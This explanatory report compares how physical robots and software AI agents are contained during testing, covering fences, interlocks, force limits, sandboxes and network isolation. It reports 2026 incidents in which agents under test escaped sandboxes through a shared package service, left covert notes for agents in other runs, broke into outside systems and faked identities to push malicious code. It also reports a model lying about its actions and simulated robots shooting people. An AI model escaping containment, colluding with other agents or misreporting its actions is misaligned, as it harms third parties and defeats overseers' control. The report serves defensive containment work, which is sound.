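# Containment in the testing of AI agents: physical robots and software agents compared

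## What is being contained: software agents, robots and language models that drive robots

Containment means the measures that limit the harm an AI agent can do during testing, whatever it tries to do. Examples include a fence around a robot arm and a computer with no access to the internet. An agent here is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, looking at the result of each action before taking the next. A software agent is a language model that acts by calling digital tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. An embodied agent is an AI system whose outputs move a physical machine, such as a factory arm, a four-legged robot, a drone or a laboratory instrument.

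Robot safety is a much older field than the safety of software agents. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have worked on it for decades, and describes "embodied AI" as partly a marketing term for the latest stage of ordinary robotics. The familiar protections in robot safety are physical, such as cages and stop buttons. Testers of software agents took their methods from computer security. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces the word "sandbox" to that field, where it means an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. The two sets of methods were developed for different machines, but the same language model can now write code in a sandbox and steer a robot, so it makes sense to ask which methods should still apply when it moves from one to the other.

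### Able to, as against inclined to

Containing an agent differs from making it behave well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one failure could do. Training, written instructions and filters on the model's inputs and outputs make failures less likely by shaping what the agent tends to do. Containment limits the damage by restricting what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent cannot leak a password that never enters its sandbox, whether the idea of leaking it came from a user, an attacker or the model.

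Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports figures that show why it wants both good behaviour from the model and boundaries around it. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, the rate rose to 5 or 6%. That is good behaviour by most standards, but a weak basis for protecting a whole system if the attacker can keep trying. Boundaries also fail. In the sandbox incidents of 2026, models under test acted against real outside systems over internet connections that testers had left open, some on purpose and some by mistake.

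AI systems need containment more in tests than in ordinary use, partly because nobody yet knows what they will do and partly because testers often switch the safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, runs some cybersecurity tests with the developers' filters disabled and with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the aim is to measure the most that a model can do, and a filter that blocks the attempt hides the ability. Anthropic, in an assessment of its own incidents, calls running without cyber safeguards standard for this kind of evaluation. The layers that protect ordinary users are therefore missing when the model gets its hardest and most dangerous tasks. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

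### One turn of the cycle

A software agent runs in a loop. The software around the model, called a harness, passes it observations, carries out its tool calls and can refuse them. At each turn, the harness gathers the task, the record so far and the latest result for the model to read. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it, for example "run the tests". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the record, and the next turn begins. The task ends when a reply contains no tool call.

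The same loop can run a robot. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a harness modelled on coding agents and tested on three robots. Suppose a user asks for a cup. The harness collects camera images, laser measurements of the distance to obstacles, and a list of the objects seen so far. The model replies with a call to navigate to the cup. Before the robot moves, a check that the model cannot skip takes a new distance reading and can block or shorten the move. A navigation program then drives the motors. On the next turn the model calls a grasping tool, the arm moves, and a separate model uses the camera images to check whether the grasp worked. Thea allows only one call per turn because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

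Whether it drives a software agent or a robot, a language model produces only text. On a robot, the text passes through more stages before it has an effect: code, libraries of skills, motion planners, controllers and finally an actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical effect. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore concludes that a tester cannot judge safety by whether the model agreed to a request in words, and has to follow the effect through to the final state of the room. An engineer can also set a limit at each hand-over between stages.

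### Four ways to drive a machine

How much a language model can do with a robot depends heavily on where in that chain its commands enter. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Anthropic in July 2026 by comparing four interfaces, using twelve models from five developers. The tasks ranged from toy control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, to controlling a simulated arm with seven joints, a simulated humanoid (the Unitree G1, with 29 joints) and a four-legged robot (the Unitree Go2, with 12). The Go2 tests took place both in simulation and in a real office.

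| Interface | What the language model produces | What moves the joints from moment to moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A force, torque or small movement at every step | The model's own commands | 0 to 5.5% full success on arm tasks |
| Written code | A controller program in Python | The program | The best models balanced the simulated Go2 for nearly two seconds |
| Training | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | A newly trained network | Newer models trained better controllers, but none that stood the humanoid up |
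| Pretrained policy | High-level commands, or corrections to proposed movements | A separate network, trained beforehand | Simple navigation, and arm results far above direct control |

The arm figures come from a simulated kitchen with 40 tasks such as "put the plate on the stove". After each movement, the model received images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and it replied with seven numbers describing the gripper's next motion. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished 5.5% of its trials, and several models finished none. Newer models got further before failing, in that they more often reached the right object and touched or grasped it.

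A pretrained policy is a separate neural network that turns high-level commands or camera images into joint movements. When Berman and colleagues put one between the model and the arm, every model's success rose substantially. The policy proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On familiar tasks, however, every language model did worse than the policy did by itself, because the models overrode good proposals. The supervision helped on three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone, where Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Under direct control, a cursor that Mythos Preview could move over the camera image to read the object and distance at that point raised its success from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. A tester who examines a model without a good controller will underestimate what it can do with one.

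Speed is the other reason the interface matters. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes roughly 83 decisions a second, but without extended reasoning the models made only about 0.2 to 0.4. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model thought. Their results for direct control of legged robots are an upper bound on performance with real hardware, where the robot would have fallen over. They left the simulator running for an arm bolted to a table, since it does not need to balance. They consider a stationary arm controlled by a language model a plausible product already, in laboratories and light manufacturing.

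The four interfaces differ greatly in what a containment harness can inspect. Under direct control, every movement command passes through the harness. A controller written by the model passes through once, as a program, and then runs at full speed without calling the model again. A network that the model has trained is even harder to inspect, because nobody can work out its intent by reading its weights. Commands to a pretrained policy are short and readable ("forward, half a metre per second"), so they are easy to limit, but the policy produces the actual motion and may do so badly.

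The low success rates are already going out of date. By December 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cited results in which OpenAI's Astra model beat the best specialised robot policies at manipulation. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test that gives general models a simulated G1 humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice episodes for each task. Models may keep only the notes and code they wrote in practice. Connecting a model to a robot is no longer much of an obstacle either. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog and wrote software for it. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that every team finished, the model needed under ten minutes, compared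 with 181 minutes for a team of non-experts using an earlier Claude and 361 minutes for a team without Claude. Opus 4.7 still could not use the dog to nudge a beach ball home with any control.

### Where the robot's situation differs

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that the principles of digital agents largely apply to robots, but the assumptions that make those agents reliable do not. Five of those assumptions matter for containment.

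A software agent can read the exact state of its world. Source code, for example, is text that a program can search in full. A robot has to work from sensor data, which in Thea's case is 30 colour-and-depth images a second, each showing part of the room from one side. Wang and colleagues therefore had to build a list of objects, with a rough position for each, a confidence score and the time when the robot last saw it. The accuracy of this list limits how well a safety rule such as "stay away from people" can work.

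Software also reports whether an action worked, because a command returns a success or failure code when it ends. A robot gets no equivalent signal when its gripper closes, whether it holds the cup, the rim of the cup or air. Thea instead uses the separate judging model, which sees only the current camera images and a short description of success. The judge does not read the acting model's own account, which may be untrue. In 62 of 100 runs of one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office though it knew or suspected that it had. Across 90 moments taken from the three robots, Thea's judge was right 93.3% of the time. Its errors were all of the worse kind, passing 6.7% of failed actions and 13.3% of unfinished ones as successes.

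Wang and colleagues also work out what imperfect judging costs. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps with no checking succeed with probability p^n, so five steps at p = 0.8 succeed 33% of the time. Now let a judge of accuracy α order another attempt whenever it reports failure, up to k attempts in all. The chance r that it orders one is

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α,

which adds the successes it misreads to the failures it catches. The chance that a step truly succeeds becomes

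pα(1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

With α = 0.93 and k = 5, the five-step task succeeds 91% of the time. A perfect judge would raise this to 99.8%, and software provides something close to one without extra work.

This arithmetic assumes the robot can retry after every failure. Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative because a good harness uses the result of one attempt to adjust the next. That is fair for a missed grasp, but not for a glass that has hit the floor. The comparison with software is most difficult for failures like this, which the robot cannot retry. Wang and colleagues write that coding agents have permission rules and a sandbox, whereas "no sandbox contains a physical action" and many actions cannot be undone. They conclude that a robot's safety checks must come before the movement.

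A steel fence can contain a robot's swinging arm quite well, and Singh and colleagues count even a supervised real-world trial as a sandbox if it has isolation, monitoring and a way to intervene. But nobody can let a robot act in a disposable copy of the room and then throw the copy away. Simulation offers only an approximate copy, with problems of its own. Software testers do have disposable copies. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, for instance, it works in a container whose files last only for the session. However, no one can recall an email or a stolen file once it has left the container. A software agent with outbound access, meaning any route by which a program in a sandbox can send data to systems outside it, is therefore in much the same position as the robot.

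Harm from a moving machine tends to happen at once. During Berman and colleagues' office trials, the real Go2 walked into a small bin that the model had judged to be out of the robot's way, caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Some digital harm, such as deleting a database, is just as quick, but much of it builds up over many steps. The runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. AISI's security team had every run stopped within an hour of receiving its alert, which is a respectable response time on a network but would be too slow to prevent harm from a robot arm.

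The last difference is that software agents are easier to copy than robots. Berman and colleagues could run 200 simulated arm trials per model, but they could not collect large numbers of trials on the real Go2 because one robot does one thing at a time. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents like its own. No laboratory could produce a record of that size with physical robots, so evidence about rare failures is far easier to get for software. Easy copying also means that one flaw in a software agent can take effect in thousands of places at once. A language model that drives a robot is as easy to copy as other software, but the robot's body is not.

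### Malfunction, misuse and harmful means

Harm from an agent under test can come from three sources. One is malfunction, where the system fails at its task because a part breaks or because it misreads its surroundings. The dragged bin is one example. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes another, in which Claude Fable 5 beat a strong baseline on four of five drone-control tasks and then flew a real drone at a wall that it mistook for a doorway. Behaving well in conversation does little to prevent such errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, once as written questions and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always did the right thing in writing, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers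 chose the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

People can also misuse a working system. RoboHarm, a test from September 2026, put three AI systems in charge of real two-armed robots and asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. The figure in the title of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, is the highest rate of attempts. Misuse includes outsiders planting instructions where an agent will read them, though Anthropic lists these people separately as external attackers. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes a difficulty with stopping misuse at the harness. When a general coding agent drives the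 arm, calls that each look harmless can combine to produce a harmful result, so a filter that examines one call at a time may pass them all.

The remaining source is an agent that pursues its task by harmful means, although nobody asked for the harm and nothing malfunctioned. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models a simulated delivery robot and told them only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. Three newer models (Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2) never shot anyone. Anthropic found a similar disposition in its cybersecurity incidents and calls it recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. This case is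 harder to classify, because the shooting didn't help the delivery and nobody had asked for it.

A boundary should hold against a malfunctioning robot, an attacker and an agent pursuing a hard task, but they test it in different ways. A malfunctioning arm hits the fence wherever its motion takes it. An attacker, or an agent with a hard task and many hours to work on it, will try one route after another until it finds a way through. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes and are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If that is right, containment designed for malfunction will look more successful than it is as models improve, because they will make fewer of the mistakes it was designed to stop.

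## Barriers: cages, tethers and network isolation

A barrier limits harm without anyone having to judge what the agent is doing, so it is the natural first layer of containment for both robots and software. But it must have no gaps, and the sandbox incidents of 2026 came from three sets of tests whose barriers all had one.

### Guards, gates and light beams

The simplest barrier around an industrial robot is a fixed guard, a panel of steel mesh or clear plastic that comes off only with a tool. It keeps people out of the arm's reach, and a strong enough panel also stops parts that fly out of the gripper. But people need to get in to clear jams, make repairs and teach the robot new positions. Most robot cells (the enclosed areas where industrial arms work) therefore have a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens.

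Light curtains and laser scanners detect people approaching a robot without the need for a gate. A light curtain is a column of infrared transmitters facing a column of receivers across an opening, and the robot stops when something breaks a beam. Closely spaced beams can detect a finger, while widely spaced ones detect only a whole body. A laser scanner usually sits near the floor and sweeps a beam around, timing the reflections to measure distances. Engineers define zones on the floor, often so that the robot slows when a person enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. Both devices let people and materials through easily, but neither can hold anything in, so they can't stop a flying part. They protect a person only if the robot can stop in time.

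The main rules for combining these devices are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the cell. The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition of part 2 on 5 February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and mainly aimed to make explicit the requirements for safety functions that the old text had only implied. A safety function, such as an interlocked gate, is engineered and rated to prevent injury when other parts fail.

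Part 2 emphasizes risk assessment. The company that builds a cell works out what people will do there, including cleaning and repairs, how each task could hurt someone, and which safeguards would prevent it. The same arm may need a full fence in one factory and only a scanner in another. The new edition adds guidance on loading and unloading by hand, which ISO had published separately, and cybersecurity requirements where these affect the robot's safety.

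Suppose a technician opens the gate of a typical cell while the arm is moving. The gate's switch has two independent circuits, so the opening is detected even if one contact sticks. Both circuits break, and a safety controller, separate from the program that moves the arm, triggers a stop. The arm slows in a controlled way, then the controller cuts power to the motors and brakes clamp the joints. (If the machine takes long to stop, a lock may hold the gate shut until it is at rest.) The technician can now walk in. Closing the gate does not restart the robot. Someone has to check from outside that the cell is empty, press a reset button that is out of reach from inside, and then give a separate start command. Many sites also have the technician put a personal padlock on the gate or the power switch, so that no one else can restart the cell by mistake.

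The interlock does not depend on the program that drives the arm, so it would work just as well if a language model had written that program. When an interlock is defeated, it is usually because a worker who finds the stops a nuisance has bypassed the switch, for instance by taping a spare magnet to it. Manufacturers now sell coded switches that respond only to a matching part. The arm itself never tampers with the gate, so designers of a robot cell worry mostly about people entering it, while designers of a sandbox have to worry about the agent escaping.

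### Frames and tethers for robots that fall

The main problem with humanoids and other legged robots is falling over, which a fence does little to prevent. Laboratories therefore often test them under an overhead frame, with a strap or rope connecting the frame to the robot's body. The rope stays slack while the robot is upright and takes its weight when it falls. In some set-ups the rope hangs from a trolley on a rail, so that the robot can walk a few metres.

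A safety rope that is too tight carries some of the robot's weight and makes its balance look better than it is, while one that is too loose lets the robot hit the floor or swing into something. The frame that holds the rope mainly protects an expensive machine, but it also stops the robot from falling on anyone next to it. Some robots under test also have a cable that carries power, data or a stop signal. The cable keeps working when a radio link fails and limits how far the robot can go, but it can drag and snag.

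ISO 10218 is of limited help here. Akshay Chalana, in a comment on the article in The Robot Report, explains that the new edition can cover arms on a moving base, including a humanoid's, but not the hazards of the base's own movement. The standard also applies only in industrial settings. For both reasons, it does not cover a humanoid that falls over in a laboratory. Overhead frames have practical limits too. The robot dog that dragged a bin through an office in Berman and colleagues' trials had to find its way around furniture, and no overhead frame could have followed it.

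### Containers, virtual machines and closed networks

A sandbox has to separate the agent's programs from the computer that runs them, and that computer from the network. Containers provide the first kind of separation with the least overhead, by giving each program its own files and a restricted view of the machine. They start almost instantly, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single flaw there can let a program escape from any of them.

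A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the imitation. To reach the real computer, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. This is a much stronger barrier, but it takes more memory and longer to start. Small single-purpose virtual machines, often called microVMs, use less memory and start in a fraction of a second because they imitate only the few devices that one job needs. They also contain less code in which an attacker could find a flaw, and testers can delete them after one run.

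Stronger isolation from the host computer does not restrict an agent's network access. Testers can restrict it with a firewall that blocks all outbound connections except those on a short approved list. Blocking only a list of forbidden destinations is less reliable, because the agent can still reach any that testers forget to include. The firewall also has to be outside the sandbox, because an agent that takes control of its own machine can change any rules stored there. In practice, the approved list is rarely empty, since agents often need to install software.

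Passwords and API keys (codes that identify a program to an online service) can also give an agent a way out, so testers try to keep them outside the sandbox. One method is to store the key in a relay, which checks each request from the sandboxed program, adds the key and passes the request on. Some agents have to hold credentials themselves. For these, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends credentials that expire soon and that testers can quickly revoke.

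Agents may also need barriers between them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five boundaries at which isolation can fail: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. It classifies each failure by the boundary that failed first, because a failure at one often spreads to the others. A virtual machine does a lot to protect the execution boundary, but very little to protect the boundary between agents if every agent can write to the same service.

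### A worked example: the Inspect toolkit

Inspect is AISI's open-source framework for testing what models can do, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes its sandboxes. Inspect, the harness, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model or a copy of its API key.

AISI says that everything inside the sandbox is "explicitly allowed and initiated by Inspect". This is true of each command, but a command can start a program that does many things Inspect did not individually approve. Output also has to leave the sandbox, and AISI is considering the risk that an agent could use that output to attack Inspect's own code. At the time of the release, though, AISI was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident.

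The toolkit rates isolation on three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents it from escaping to the host computer, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can contact. Testers choose among three plug-ins. Docker Compose runs a few containers together and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes runs larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests, such as those that ask a model to try to escape. A senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead are supposed to agree on the settings for each test.

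Separating the axes is useful because testers can easily be strict on one and lax on another. AISI built the toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too rigid. Some could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit let testers choose whether to allow such access. In AISI's test of July 2026, host isolation was strong because virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the testers had left the network open.

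### Three barriers in the summer of 2026

The three sets of incidents differ most in the state of the barrier when the agents reached the outside world.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's models | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the barrier | Meant to be sealed, but breached through a shared service | Believed sealed, but open to the internet | Open on purpose |
| Who built the environment | OpenAI | Irregular, an outside testing company | AISI |
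| Known extent | Agents in multiple test runs | Six runs out of 141,006 in the first review, and a further incident found later | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Main target | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | Systems of several unrelated organisations | An open-source project and its maintainers |

The sandboxes at OpenAI had no direct internet access. Agents installed software through a package service that OpenAI hosted inside its research network and that many sandboxes shared. Starting on 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. They searched for material related to their test, and some concluded that Hugging Face might have it. They used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code in 41 places in its production systems and download four private code repositories.

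More than one barrier failed. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, so the network barrier failed only at the opening OpenAI had made for legitimate use.

The service had also failed before. Agents used a flaw in it to reach the internet on 26 May, and a month later other agents gained administrator control of it. They kept that control until their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable parts, removed the shared login from new sandboxes and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were using another flaw. Each repair was reasonable, but agents skilled at finding flaws could still all reach the same complicated piece of software.

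The trouble began even earlier, in mid-May, if we follow Jing and colleagues' rule of looking for the first boundary to fail. All the agents had the same login for the package service, and some began using it to leave notes for agents in other runs, which they could do without exploiting a flaw. Information in the notes then helped agents get onto the internet on 26 May. OpenAI had isolated the sandboxes from the outside much better than from each other.

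Anthropic's models reached the internet without breaching any barrier. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although the models had been instructed that they had none. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly with basic techniques. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

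A fourth incident came to light in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it dated from January 2026 and involved the same testing company and the same kind of mistake. So at least some of these environments had been open for months before anybody noticed. There was no barrier to break through, and trying to reach an outside website before each test would have revealed this.

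AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code.

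AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but its own barriers did little to prevent any. A maintainer of the project rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in their own isolated environment. None of the agents tried to break into AISI's other systems, so the virtual machines, the strong part of the set-up, were never really tested. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. He thought agents with open internet access and no cyber filters were always likely to attack real targets. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

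### What each body rebuilt

OpenAI, which had the most to rebuild, now assumes in its design that an attacker can compromise any sandbox, service or computer, including through an unknown flaw. High-risk tests must run in virtual machines that cannot reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content. Separate network controls restrict the tests at the sandbox and across the whole computing cluster, and OpenAI is adding controls that prevent a sandbox from changing its own network limits. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services. Some of this work was still in progress when OpenAI described it.

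Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default and no outside connection except to the model, with the keys kept outside the sandbox. Testers should check these settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and added a monitor that can end a run.

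Anthropic had started tightening its internal security in April, well before the incidents became public. The changes included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This work strengthened the barriers around its most valuable systems, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and the incidents happened outside the systems it had strengthened. A later review of Anthropic's internal sandboxes found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none that let them compromise anything outside.

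AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. It had made all three changes by 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI now requires a specific justification each time a test is given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

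Anthropic also wants every prompt to state what is off limits. Like a painted line on a factory floor, such an instruction marks a boundary without blocking access, but it can work well. In early experiments at OpenAI, agents were far less likely to break into systems outside the test when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial coding product. In some cases, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level. That is a large effect for a simple measure, which makes it well worth using. Over thousands of runs, however, even a low rate can produce an incident, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns testers not to rely on prompts alone.

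### How far the comparison holds

A cage confines a robot's body but not its network connection. If the language model that drives a caged arm can also use a command line on a connected laptop, the cage does nothing to stop it from sending data or attacking another computer. A sandbox controls where data can go, but if one of the approved connections leads to a motor, a permitted message can trigger a movement that breaks someone's wrist. A robot run by a language model needs both a cage and a sandbox, because neither makes up for gaps in the other.

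Both kinds of barrier tend to fail at openings made for legitimate work. A robot cell, for instance, needs a hatch for materials. If pallets arrive on a conveyor, a light curtain across the hatch would stop the robot every time one came in. Engineers therefore add sensors that detect a pallet and switch the curtain off while it passes, which is called muting. If the sensors misidentify a person as a pallet, or a person slips in beside one, the robot keeps moving. Similarly, agents got out through OpenAI's package service, which was there to let software in.

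The hatch in the fence does have some advantages over a package service. It is visible, it does one simple job, and the robot does not study it for weaknesses. A package service is a large program with many functions that its users never need, any of which may contain a flaw. Narrowing the opening helps in both cases. A hatch can be too small for a person to fit through, and a sandbox can have the packages for a task installed in advance, so that it needs no package service. Installing packages in advance is awkward when testers cannot predict what a capable agent will need, which is the reason AISI gives for wanting flexible sandboxes.

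Opening the barrier around a robot cell stops the machine, a feature that the sandboxes of 2026 lacked. When agents in OpenAI's and Irregular's environments reached the internet, their runs continued. Anthropic's new monitor comes closer to an interlock, since it ends the task if a model unexpectedly gets internet access. But it is a classifier that has to recognise what is happening, whereas a gate switch only detects whether the gate is open. The automated probes that OpenAI is adding, which regularly test whether its controls still work, are more like the switch. If a failed probe halted every run behind that barrier, software testers would have something very close to an interlocked gate. The rule about resetting seems worth copying too. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking the package service offline, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that agents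 had been exchanging messages through it.

For both robots and software agents, a closed barrier removes part of what some tests are meant to study. Testers can't learn how a robot behaves around people if a fence keeps people away from it. Robots that share a workspace with people rely on speed and force limits instead of a fence, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 brings the rules for them into the main standard. Software testers have a similar problem with internet access. AISI wants its new controls to keep the realism its tests need, and Anthropic allows internet access in some evaluations if testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

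Replacing a worker with a dummy, or the live internet with stored web pages, can help, but neither substitute reacts as a person would. AISI's agent invented false identities after a real maintainer's project was an obstacle to its goal. With a stored copy of the project, the agent would have had no maintainer to persuade.

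## Limits on each action: speed, force and workspace limits, and permission scoping

When a closed barrier would defeat the purpose of a test, testers can limit each action instead. On a robot, they limit how fast the arm moves, how hard it presses and where it can go. For a software agent, they use permission scoping, giving it only the tools, credentials and data needed for its task. Designers of factory robots could assume that the robot would not alter its own limits, but when a language model is in control, testers have to check that assumption for every limit they set.

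### Low speed and a fixed workspace

Speed limits for robots near people are about as old as robot standards. A technician teaching an arm a new movement often stands within its reach and moves it step by step with a portable control called a teach pendant. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, reported in a 1987 directive that the American robot standard recommended at most 10 inches (250 mm) per second for this work, and OSHA keeps the figure in its current technical manual. At that speed the arm takes two seconds to cover half a metre, so a trained person has time to step back or to stop the arm by releasing the pendant's enabling switch. OSHA also cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal production, and testing an AI system on a robot consists entirely of that kind of work.

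Workspace limits restrict where the robot can go, since an arm can usually reach much further than one task requires. Engineers can bolt a stop to a joint so that it cannot turn past a certain angle. They can also have a safety controller calculate the arm's position from its joint angles and stop the arm at a virtual boundary. *Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, recommends such boundaries for keeping the arm away from people's heads and necks. For greater hazards, it also recommends monitoring individual joints, because the elbow can swing outside the boundary while the gripper stays inside.

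A speed written into the robot's program is much weaker than a monitored speed limit. The program sets the speed that the arm aims for, and whoever writes the program can raise it. A monitored limit is a safety function: a separate controller measures the arm's actual speed and stops the arm if it exceeds the limit. Under DGUV's rules, engineers who measure how hard a robot can hit someone must ignore any limit that is not a safety function, either by switching it off or by assuming the worst the robot can do. The same rule would suit language models well. Engineers would then ignore any speed limit in the model's instructions or in code that the model wrote. Manufacturers should soon have more safety functions to offer. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires, compared with just a few in 2011.

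Somebody has to be able to change the safety settings, because a new job may need a different speed or boundary. DGUV wants a person to hold an enabling switch while making such changes, and rules out any design in which changing or deselecting a limit could create a hazard. OSHA also suggests checksums, which are short codes that a computer calculates from all the safety settings. If the code has changed, a setting has changed. A checksum reveals a change but doesn't prevent it, and checking only at periodic inspections is too infrequent for an agent that works through the night. Testers could compare the code before every run with a reference copy kept on a computer that the agent can't reach.

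An agent may also defeat a limit without changing it. Many arms estimate contact force by comparing the motors' actual effort with the effort that the arm and its load should need. On some arms, an ordinary program can set the load value. If that value is wrong, the force estimate is wrong, and the robot may press harder than the limit allows. The part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot itself, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate requirements for setting the load and the position of the tool. Testers who lock the force limit should also lock the load and tool position settings.

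### How hard a robot may press

Robots that work beside people will sometimes touch them. With power and force limiting, engineers accept this and keep any contact gentle enough for the body part touched. Their thresholds come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. The DGUV figures below apply to clamping, where the robot traps a body part against something.

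| Body region | Highest force (newtons) | Highest pressure (newtons per square centimetre) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 to 250 |

A force of 65 newtons is about the weight of 6.6 kg. The force and pressure limits both double for a brief knock in open space, where the person can move away, but not for the skull or face. The robot has to stay within both limits because a padded arm can knock someone over while exerting negligible pressure, and a thin edge can hurt with very little force.

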